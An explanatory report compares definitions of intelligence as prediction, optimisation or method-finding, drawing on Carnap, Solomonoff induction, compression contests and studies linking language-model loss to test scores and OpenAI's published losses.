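# What intelligence is: prediction, optimisation, or the generation of better methods

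## The three answers and how to judge them

Intelligence is the general ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People have it, and on most views so do some animals and machines. Psychologists have tested for it since the early 1900s, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1940s, but neither group has agreed on what it is. This report compares three answers, which define intelligence mainly as prediction, as optimisation, or as finding better methods.

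On the prediction account, intelligence is the ability to assign high probability to what turns out to be true or to happen. The better a system anticipates what it has not yet seen, the more intelligent it is, and its usual score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. An early proponent, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, wrote about thought rather than intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he called the power of predicting events "one of the most fundamental properties of thought". An engineer can work out whether a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds it. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, adds up oscillations so that its output follows the sea level. Craik hypothesised that the brain is likewise a small-scale model of the world that can run ahead of events.

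On the optimisation account, intelligence consists in steering the world toward outcomes that rank high by some goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a version of this account in 1976, when they described intelligent action as "behavior appropriate to the ends of the system" that also adapts to the demands of the environment.

On the method account, intelligence means producing better problem-solving procedures than one started with. The French philosopher Henri Bergson came close to this view in *Creative Evolution* (1907), where he defined intelligence as the faculty of making artificial objects, especially "tools to make tools", and of varying the manufacture without limit. He contrasted intelligence with instinct. An insect's instrument is part of its body, does one job superbly, and cannot change unless the species changes. A made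 tool is clumsy and requires effort, but it can take any form and serve any purpose. Bergson thought this advantage appeared only late, when people began to build machines that build machines.

These three accounts are among many proposals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including Newell and Simon. They summarised the common features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they have also expressed as a formula. Nine of the 18 AI definitions contain the word "goal", but none of the 71 contains "predict". Professional usage therefore favours the optimisation account, and the prediction account needs other support. The method account has scattered support, most neatly in the psychologist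 Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity". Twelve of the 18 collective definitions mention learning, which none of the three accounts explicitly includes, so each has to treat it as the way a system gets better predictions, results or methods.

An account of intelligence can include all of these activities, and the dispute is over which of them the others depend on. *What Are Intelligence?* (Davis, 1998), for example, lists prediction and intentional action, along with reasoning and response to change, as the behaviours people commonly use to tell intelligence from instinct.

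### What a definition is for

People disagree about what intelligence is partly because they want different things from a definition. They may want it to capture how the word is ordinarily used, to provide a measure, or to explain why some systems succeed where others fail. In the case of heat, a dictionary can record how people use the word "warm". A thermometer provides a measure, so two people who disagree about whether a room is warm can still agree that it is 19 degrees. The theory that ties temperature to the motion of molecules explains, for instance, why a heated gas expands.

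Few have argued that ordinary usage should settle what intelligence means. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that if common usage fixed the meaning of "machine" and "think", a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think. He found this absurd and replaced the question with another. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separates dictionary definitions from working definitions. Surveys can establish a dictionary definition because it describes how people already use a word. A researcher proposes a working definition, which prescribes a use, in order to get something done.

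A measure of intelligence need not explain it. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This definition gives a score to anyone who takes the test, but it doesn't explain why someone scores high.

If intelligence is just success at reaching goals, then "she succeeded because she is intelligent" explains nothing unless she had already shown her intelligence on other tasks. The prediction account looks better here, because predicting the weather is different from bringing in the harvest and can help explain it.

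### Carnap's four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty with the word "probability". His remedy, set out most fully in 1950, was explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He offered four tests for judging the replacement, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The replacement should be similar to the old concept, which means it should fit most, but not necessarily all, of the cases where people used the old one. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, Carnap's own example was the everyday word "fish", which once covered whales until biologists found it useful to exclude them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives an example that fails this test, defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. Wang sets stricter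 limits for intelligence. A definition must apply to a normal human being, must allow for intelligent animals and machines, and should exclude an ordinary program for sorting a list.

Exactness means that the rules for using the concept tie it to other scientific concepts. Wang takes this to rule out defining intelligence in terms of "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", unless someone defines those first. Fruitfulness means the concept helps people state general laws or prove theorems. Simplicity comes last, and Carnap wanted only as much of it as the other three tests allow.

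The four tests conflict with one another, and Wang concedes that researchers weigh them by taste, so the same tests can lead to different definitions. Wang applies them and arrives at adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen applies them to six candidates and prefers the ability to predict, but finds that prediction alone leaves its link to behaviour and benefit unexplained, and so adds an ability to profit from one's predictions. Carnap's view allows for this disagreement, because he held that an explication is more or less satisfactory, never right or wrong.

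Carnap concluded that people had been using the word "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that much of the argument about probability came from confusing them. People may also be using "intelligence" for different things, and much of the argument about it may come from the same kind of confusion.

In 1963 the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject. Carnap answered that the original puzzle often came from loose language and deserved to disappear. Both men have a point about intelligence. A stipulated definition will not satisfy someone who wonders whether a chess program is *really* intelligent. But if the quantity it defines helps an engineer predict what the program can do, the definition has a practical use that the original question lacked.

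### Yudkowsky's demands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who defends the optimisation account, set out more specific requirements in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), part of an argument with the economist Robin Hanson. He wanted a definition to give a quantity rather than a yes or no, just as an aircraft designer wants to know how much lift a wing gives. He also wanted the measure to be free of human peculiarities. By analogy, he thought a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon would not have helped the Wright brothers.

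He also wanted to compare systems that have different goals, which is difficult. Suppose a commuter scores three routes to work at 10, 6 and 1. Multiplying each score by 5 and adding 3 gives 53, 33 and 8, which represent the same preferences. The size of the scores is therefore arbitrary, so we can't rank two agents by the average score each achieves on its own scale.

Finally, he wanted the definition to give credit for creative shortcuts. Taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is illegal in chess, but most of life has no such rules, and a measure limited to permitted moves would miss some of the cleverest behaviour. Yudkowsky admitted that this conflicts with the wish for a practical test. Under his definition, people can estimate the figure for a real-world problem but can't calculate it exactly.

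The demands for a number and for freedom from human peculiarities are fair to all three accounts. A number is hardest to supply for the method account, because one method can be faster than another but work on fewer problems. The demands about goals and shortcuts are less neutral. They presuppose that an intelligent system has goals, and a defender of the prediction account can reply that a weather model has none.

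### Whether any definition needs to win

Some people doubt that it is worth choosing among the three answers. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also uses the example of the Wright brothers. They never had to define flying, and anyone could see their machines improve. Vastola accepts this but still thinks a rough definition helps to separate useful questions from idle ones. Sohl-Dickstein and Yudkowsky draw opposite lessons from the Wrights, but the lessons are compatible, because the Wrights had to take lift into account even though they didn't have to decide what counts as flight.

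The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went further in the section *Intelligence* of *The Society of Mind*. He first takes the word in its usual sense, the ability to solve hard problems. An imagined critic then asks about coral animals, which build on a larger scale than the pyramids. Minsky replies that these animals don't solve problems, since they only use procedures that evolution has put into them. He doesn't call evolution intelligent either, because people also use the word to stress speed, and evolution is slow. After revising the meaning twice, he gives up on definition and proposes that "intelligence" is our name for whichever problem-solving processes we do not yet understand. This captures well how people use the word, but it would be a poor measure of intelligence, because a chess program would become less intelligent whenever someone learned how it worked.

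In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam (2024) also make intelligence depend on the observer. They argue that it is a label people have given to a set of separate traits, such as planning, tool use and number sense, that helped human ancestors survive. Because the traits occur together in humans, people expect them to occur together elsewhere, and half assume that a sea otter can count when they see it use a tool. People apply the label when a behaviour surprises them. They call a ground squirrel clever when it rubs chewed snakeskin on its fur to hide its scent, and stupid when it freezes in front of a car, though both behaviours help it against its natural predators.

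That is good evidence about when people use the word, but weaker evidence about whether there is anything to measure. One of Desmond and Haslam's own examples counts against their view. *Portia* spiders plan a winding route to their prey and keep to it after the prey is out of sight. As Desmond and Haslam remark, learning this changes human expectations but not the spider. So the spider has an ability that does not depend on who is watching, and a definition of intelligence could try to describe that ability.

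*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a milder objection. It criticises the "linear model", which places all minds on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Charts of an "intelligence explosion" need such a scale for their vertical axis. Vastola borrows a comparison from the physicist Max Tegmark, that nobody would award Olympic medals by a single "athletic quotient", because the build that lifts 500 kilograms is wrong for gymnastics. All three accounts are compatible with this objection. A system may predict proteins well and people badly, and its ability to steer outcomes or find methods may be just as uneven. But none of the accounts can yield a single number for intelligence until someone decides which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

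### Shared tools

All three accounts use the *bit*, a measure of how improbable something is. An event of probability *p* has −log₂ *p* bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/1,024, or ten bits. If a forecaster gives rain a one-in-eight chance and it rains, the rain surprises her by three bits.

A *search space* is the set of all candidates to be searched for a good one. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and it takes about 13.3 bits of information to identify the one that opens the lock. A fifth dial multiplies the number of settings by ten but adds only about 3.3 bits.

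A *goal* here means a ranking of outcomes from better to worse that doesn't specify how much better one is than another. For example, a commuter might rank eight possible routes by speed. If she takes the second fastest, two of the eight routes are at least as good as hers. That proportion is one quarter, which corresponds to two bits (−log₂ ¼ = 2). Optimisation power is the same measure applied to outcomes in general.

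*Description length* is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given object. A million zeros have a very short description, but the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

Rarity and description length are easy to confuse, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example in which they differ greatly. The task is to output ten million bits such that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so the target has a rarity of 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. Many more ten-million-bit audio files contain a pleasant-sounding song, so that target is less rare, but it is far harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the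 first task seems easy only because the reader has already thought of the short program, without noticing the effort, and that it would be the harder of the two for someone guessing blindly against a tester that returns only pass or fail. The commenter answered that a tester with a graded score would make it easy again. Both are right, because the difficulty of reaching a target depends on what the searcher knows and what feedback it gets, as well as on the target's rarity.

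The last distinction is between an *answer* and a *method*. The answer to 17 × 24 is 408, which doesn't help with 18 × 25. Long multiplication is a method that works for every pair of whole numbers. In the commenter's puzzle, the string of ten million zeros is an answer, while the rule "print zero again" is a method that can produce twenty million zeros just as easily.

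## Intelligence as prediction

Anyone who defines intelligence as prediction needs a way to tell better predictors from worse ones. Counting correct statements is not enough, because useful forecasts are usually uncertain. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance isn't simply wrong if the day stays dry.

### Scoring uncertain forecasts

One simple scoring rule gives a forecaster points equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that this rule fails because it rewards false certainty. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%. A forecaster who reports 80% earns 0.8 points on wet days and 0.2 on dry ones, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement's figure of 0.64 leaves out the dry days.) A forecaster who claims to be certain of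 rain earns a full point on wet days and nothing on dry ones, for an average of 0.80.

The usual remedy is to score the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If the forecaster reports a chance *q*, her average score is 0.8 log₂ *q* + 0.2 log₂(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.8.

| Reported chance of rain | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
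| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The logarithmic scores are the forecaster's average surprise in bits, with a minus sign, so a perfect score is zero.

Other rules also reward honesty, including one based on squared errors, but the logarithmic rule has the advantage that the total score doesn't depend on how the questions are divided up. Suppose a forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8, and dry ground under a blue sky a probability of 0.5. If both happen, her surprise is 0.32 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second, or 1.32 bits in total. Someone who treats "blue and dry" as a single outcome with probability 0.4 gets the same total.

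The supplement concludes that people can score predictions objectively, because there is only one reality to check them against. That is true once somebody has chosen the questions, but the choice matters a lot because the score counts every bit equally. In a drug trial report, the result may depend on the word "not", which might account for a bit or two, while the exact wording of the rest accounts for thousands. A predictor could improve its score a lot by learning the journal's house style while learning nothing about the drug.

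### Prediction as compression

The logarithmic score is also the length of a message. A weather station might report each day's weather in zeros and ones, using a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. The codeword 0 uses up the half of all possible messages that start with 0. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a *k*-bit codeword uses up 2^−*k*. Like probabilities, these shares can't add up to more than one. The code with the shortest average message gives each kind of weather a share equal to its probability *p*. Then 2^−*k* = *p*, so its codeword is *k* = −log₂ *p* bits long.

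If sun has probability 1/2, cloud 1/4, and rain and snow 1/8 each, the lengths of the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 match the probabilities exactly. A report then takes 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for a code that ignores the probabilities.

Most probabilities call for a fractional number of bits, but a codeword can't be 0.32 bits long. Arithmetic coding instead encodes a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. The first symbol narrows that range to a slice as wide as the symbol's predicted probability, the second symbol narrows the slice in the same way, and so on. The final slice is as wide as the probability of the whole text, and the sender transmits a short binary number that falls inside it. The receiver, who has the same predictor, recovers the text by checking which slice the number falls in at each step. The computer scientist Mahoney states in *Rationale for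 a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that the result is within one bit of the ideal length for the entire text.

Conversely, a compressor is also a predictor, because turning a text into *k* bits in effect gives that text a probability of 2^−*k*. One can therefore compare even gzip, a common file compressor that mostly looks for repeated strings, directly with a language model. A predictor's *loss* is the average number of bits it needs per item. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) points out that developers minimise exactly this quantity when they first train a language model on text.

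### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that could start with no knowledge of its subject and learn any pattern that a computer can produce. The method, Solomonoff induction, represents the observations so far as a string of zeros and ones. Its hypotheses are all the programs that some fixed general-purpose computer can run. A program of *L* bits starts with a weight of 2^−*L*, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the observations. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the total weight of the remaining programs that output a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the remaining programs. When the next bit arrives, the predictor discards the programs that got it wrong and repeats the calculation.

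Suppose that only two programs are consistent with the sequence 010101. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, so it outputs 0 next. The other is 15 bits long and outputs 1. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the predictor uses the longer one.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that this scheme also resolves some old puzzles about learning from experience. One is how seeing any number of black ravens could make it likely that all ravens are black. In some systems, a law about infinitely many cases starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Solomonoff gives a starting weight above zero to every law that a program can express.

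The method works because the predictor's mixture includes the process that generates the observations, which may be random. If a program of *K* bits can describe that process, its weight in the mixture is about 2^−*K*, so the predictor gives any sequence at least about 2^−*K* times the probability that the true process gives it. The predictor's total surprise therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the true process by at most about *K* bits, however long the sequence is. If *K* is 1,000, the average excess over a million observations is at most about a thousandth of a bit per observation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar guarantee for mistakes: the predictor's expected number is not much higher than that of a predictor that knew the true process. These results assume that a computable process generates the observations. As *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024)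 cautions, they do not prove that the physical world is such a process.

The only free choice is which computer, and so which programming language, to use. This choice matters because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to the other, so the difference in length never exceeds a constant, and enough data will outweigh it. But the constant can be larger than all the data anyone has, so a badly chosen language could favour a bad theory for a very long time.

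Nobody can build the ideal predictor, and Mahoney gives a short proof of a closely related fact, that no program can compute description length. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string with a description length of at least 10,000 bits. But the second program would itself describe that string in fewer than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

The ideal also leaves out the effort a prediction takes. Mahoney imagines a file of a billion zeros encrypted with the password "foobar". A short program can generate the file, but to anyone without the password it looks like noise. Solomonoff's predictor would find the password by running every possible program. A detective who worked it out from the sender's habits would end up with the same predictions, and most people would call the detective more intelligent. A measure of predictive accuracy would give both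 the same score unless it also limited time or computing power.

### From prediction to intelligence

So far this defines a skill. The argument that this skill is intelligence has three premises: that predicting a rich world well requires a model of its causes, that having such a model is understanding, and that intelligence is understanding.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defends the first premise in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), published online by Antikythera. In 2015 his team began building the software that suggests the next word on Android phones. A program that merely counts which words follow which can finish "Once upon a", but finishing "When the cat knocked over my water glass, the keyboard got" requires some knowledge of water. Calculating the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies requires the mountain's height, a penny's thickness and a division. In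 another of his examples, a woman named Jen hasn't gone outside since her dog died, and predicting what her friends decide to do requires guessing what they think she feels. He argues that a good enough predictor of text would therefore need general knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and a grasp of other minds.

However, a predictor needs to model causes only as far as its tests require. Kelvin's tide predictor doesn't model the wind, so it can't predict a storm surge. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent learns causes only by acting and seeing what changes, and that without this a program can predict patterns of symbols but can't generalise beyond its training. This is too strong, since astronomers worked out what causes eclipses by observation alone. The premise that prediction requires modelling causes is plausible for a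 predictor that faces new conditions, but much less so for one that faces familiar ones.

The second premise owes a lot to Jeff Hawkins. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he argued that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, stores sequences of patterns and constantly uses them to predict what we will sense next. He asked readers to imagine that someone had secretly changed their front door, by moving the knob an inch or making the door heavier. They would notice within seconds, though they surely don't check every feature of the door. Hawkins inferred that the brain had predicted how the door would look and feel, and that understanding the door means having such predictions. In his view, behaviour is only a sign of intelligence, and a person lying still in the dark can still understand things. One hard question for this account is whether a predictor could be right about everything and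 still explain nothing.

Hawkins's theory is closely related to *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain's basic task is to reduce the error in its predictions. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) describe the standard version in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back only the errors, and this greatly reduces the amount of information sent. The brain can then revise its model or act to make the prediction come true.

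Even if this controversial description of the brain is correct, it does not yet explain intelligence, because a fly's brain may also reduce prediction error, and so may the brain of someone making a stupid decision. Poth and colleagues need something that comes in degrees, so they look to the accuracy of predictions and the ability to carry them from one setting to another. To do this, an animal or person has to separate a pattern from its original details and then fit it to the details of the new situation. They think living things are good at this fitting because their bodies keep them in contact with the world, while language models tend to generalise at the expense of detail. They also concede that adaptive behaviour involves more than prediction.

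Agüera y Arcas proposes that prediction and intelligence are equivalent, an idea he traces to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. But he defines intelligence as the ability to "model, predict, and influence one's future". Influencing the future means steering it, so his definition already includes part of the optimisation account. It also leads him to count every living thing, including bacteria, as intelligent to some degree.

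Chen, who used Carnap's tests to compare prediction with five other definitions of intelligence, faces the same difficulty. The other five are based on IQ scores, complex problem-solving, the pursuit of rewards, adaptation to an environment, and efficient learning. Chen prefers prediction partly because it is simple and easy to test, and partly because it helps explain the others. To gain a reward, for example, an agent needs some idea of what its actions will bring about. Chen also cites David Gamez's argument about Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Gamez regards this as a prediction task, and people who do well on it tend to do well on other intelligence tests.

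Chen describes two people who both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. Under the prediction account, they are equally intelligent, and a weather-forecasting system would also count as intelligent. Chen's extended definition also requires the ability to profit from predictions, and it has three parts. People use the first, spontaneous prediction, to plan a route across a city, and the second, reactive prediction, to jump out of the way of a truck. The third, "gainability", covers thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

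Gainability fixes the umbrella problem but undermines the claim that intelligence is prediction. Chen says that someone who is good at coming up with possible actions can be highly intelligent even if their predictions are poor, and compares a student who finds ten solutions to a mathematical problem with one who finds only one or two. If that is right, prediction is only one ingredient of intelligence. The student with ten solutions fits the method account better than the prediction account.

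### Compression contests

Because compression and prediction are equivalent, anyone can test the prediction account by measuring the size of compressed files. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has funded a contest on this principle, the Hutter Prize, since 2006. Entrants must compress a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia without losing any characters. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* makes the fairly modest claim that compressing well is "closely related" to acting intelligently.

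Mahoney, who runs a similar benchmark, makes a bolder argument based on Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed answers from a person's. If a program could calculate how likely people are to write any given string of text, it could also calculate how likely a person is to give a certain answer to a question. It would divide the probability of the question followed by that answer by the probability of the question alone. A program that picked its answers with these probabilities would be indistinguishable from a person. In the abstract of his earlier paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that ideal compression is harder than passing the test, because a judge has an imperfect idea of how people answer and a machine can exploit that.

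The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but the contests compare imperfect ones. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won the Hutter Prize by reducing the file to 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, a range that includes the winning program's result. The comparison is rough, because the Wikipedia file is full of easily predicted formatting code, while Shannon's texts had only letters and spaces. Even with this result, people don't use the winning program for advice. In the talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) observed that we don't know whether such programs succeed by learning grammar, meaning or just the formatting.

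Language models make much better compressors if one ignores their size. Greene tested several on one megabyte of English news published in 2026, about a year after the models' release, so they could not have memorised it. He also counted the models' own size, at one byte per learned number, or *weight*.

| Compressor | Bits per byte of news | With the model's weights included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 3.03 |
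| zstd, a newer file compressor | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.80 | about 4,800 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.66 | about 32,000 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 0.60 | about 112,000 |

The numbers are large because the models are much bigger than the text. Even the smallest model has 600 million weights, which take up 4.8 billion bits, while the text has only a million bytes. Greene estimates that this model would start to beat zstd at about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text.

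The contest counts the size of the weights because, without a rule like this, an entrant could store the whole file inside the decompressor and send an empty message. The figure of 0.80 measures how well the model predicts after training, while 4,800 measures the total information the receiver needs if it starts with nothing. Counting the weights may seem unfair, since a well-read person would also do terribly if the contents of her memory counted against her, and people normally judge her by what she can predict now.

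Compressing the text while learning from it avoids sending the weights without letting anyone cheat. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender uses the model's predictions to encode the first piece of text, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their models on that piece in exactly the same way, so the models stay identical for the next piece. The receiver ends up with a fully trained model without being sent its weights. The total file size is the sum of the losses along the way, plus the size of the short program that does the learning. Early pieces take more bits because the model has had little training, so a model that learns faster produces a smaller file.

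*tufazip* (He, 2026) shows how well this can work, compressing the same gigabyte of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes. This result ranked second on Mahoney's benchmark when it was submitted in September 2026. The total includes the decoder and a pretrained starting model of 4.33 megabytes. That model grows into one with 163 million weights, which learns as it processes the text. At one byte each, those weights would take up more space than the compressed file. The total comes to 0.84 bits per byte, close to what Greene's smallest model achieved on news without counting its weights.

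This makes compression a better measure than it first appears, because it can reward learning as well as knowledge. But *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting a model's size against it has cut the contest off from modern AI. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings make up for its extra size. The essay proposes allowing models of any size and testing them on changes that people make to Wikipedia after the submission deadline, so that nobody can memorise the test text in advance. Such a test would also favour knowledge of the world over knowledge of Wikipedia's formatting, though it would still give no extra weight to the facts that matter most.

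### Prediction without goals

A common objection to the prediction account is that a predictor has no goals. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence includes the ability to accomplish goals, and that a purely predictive model has no basis for ranking one state of the world above another. It can learn which symbols tend to follow others, but it doesn't treat any of them as good or bad.

Hawkins would answer that having intelligence differs from using it. Chen's umbrella case supports him more than Chen allows, because the person who gets wet may like the rain, and two people who want different things can be equally intelligent. The harder case is someone who wants to stay dry, foresees the rain and owns an umbrella, but never thinks of taking it. A defender of the prediction account can say that this person failed to predict that taking the umbrella would keep them dry. But that prediction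 is easy for anyone who considers it, and this person didn't. A score for accuracy on a given set of questions doesn't measure whether someone asks the right ones. Defenders have no good answer to this yet, and whether they can find one depends on how far prediction and steering can be separated.

Ma and Narayanan also compare the account with five established definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI research. They find that an agent would meet all five if it had motivation, could predict, understood causes and learned from experience, and they assert that prediction alone meets none of them. The finding doesn't establish the assertion, because the four together could be sufficient without each being necessary. The assertion is clearly right about Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires an agent to achieve goals, and the psychologist David Wechsler's, which requires it to act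 purposefully.

It is less clearly right about the definition given by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Compressing a text while learning from it measures something very similar, at least for the skill of predicting text, because the file is shorter when the learner needs less experience to predict well.

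A defender of the prediction account has to say that definitions that mention goals describe what people do with intelligence rather than what it is. Carnap's tests allow this kind of revision if the new concept is fruitful enough to make up for departing from those definitions. Evidence that systems that predict better also become better at tasks not scored as prediction would show that the prediction account is fruitful.

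## Whether better prediction makes language models more able

Researchers can use language models to test the claim that intelligence is prediction. Developers train a *base model* only to predict text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are. Researchers can then give it tasks scored on something other than prediction, such as writing a working program. If intelligence is prediction, a model with a lower loss should do better on these tasks, and two models with the same loss should do about equally well. Models with lower loss usually do better, but models with the same loss can differ a great deal in their results.

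### Compression and test scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 publicly available models on 12 tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. It also measured how well each model compressed web pages, code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The fewer bits per character a model needed, the higher its average test score. The relationship was almost a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line. Compression predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points, even though the models came from different companies and varied in size and design.

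The correlation depended on the type of text. A model's compression of web pages was a much poorer predictor of its mathematics scores, and its compression of code was a poor predictor of its general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a test that draws heavily on exams and textbooks, had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks. The study therefore gives good evidence that models that predict one kind of text well tend to do well on matching tasks, and weaker evidence about intelligence in general.

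Part of the link between prediction and ability also comes from how ability was measured. On MMLU, Huang and colleagues took the model's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability, so the test partly measured prediction. The programming tests don't have this problem, because they check whether the model's program works, and the correlations on them were just as strong.

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer programming models on a wider range of tasks, including repairing and explaining code. They found that scores followed a curve, with each equal reduction in bits per character multiplying the score by the same factor. They suspect that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The curve can't continue forever, since no model can score above 100%, but it suggests that a small improvement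 in a good predictor can raise the score more than the same improvement in a poor one.

### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that prediction is the source of modern AI's abilities (Pachocki, 2026). Later techniques, in Pachocki's view, are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. One such technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer. Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's base models and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. No developer would pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

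overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural-log units, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) rose from 37% to 47%.

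According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki matched fluent conversation to a loss of 0.99, effective step-by-step reasoning to 0.91, and transformative skill in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics to losses below 0.8. Pachocki also cautions that nobody knows how low the loss can go, since some of any text is unpredictable, and that small reductions near the lower limit could bring large gains in intelligence.

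The list shows that ability rose as loss fell, but OpenAI's models with lower loss were also generally newer and differed in other ways, including more training on rewards. The list was also drawn up after the abilities had appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't name them, so the forecast will be hard to test.

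OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote members of that model's team, who explain that a model can't have memorised this code from the internet because outsiders have never seen it. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models get more training on code, so a test on code may exaggerate how much they have improved at prediction in general. This worry is reasonable, because Huang and colleagues showed how much the choice of text can matter.

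Another objection is that loss per token depends on how a model splits text. Suppose two models each need 600 bits to encode a page. If one splits it into 300 tokens, its loss is 2 bits per token. If the other splits it into 250 longer tokens, its loss is 2.4, although both predict the page equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change in how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, the chart probably hides some real progress at that point. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by counting bits per character.

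### A sudden fall in loss

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The fit covers 12 of the 13 models for which OpenAI had published figures, and leaves out one that was still internal. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the figures as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining, the first stage of training, still brings improvements.

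The change in token splitting can't explain the break, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its base models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. That is plausible, and it would mean the break came from one company's history. The recent line is also based on a few models released within months of one another, so its slope could easily change.

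The break, whatever its cause, is a useful test of whether ability improves in step with loss. If it does, OpenAI's models should have improved slowly until early 2026 and much faster afterwards.

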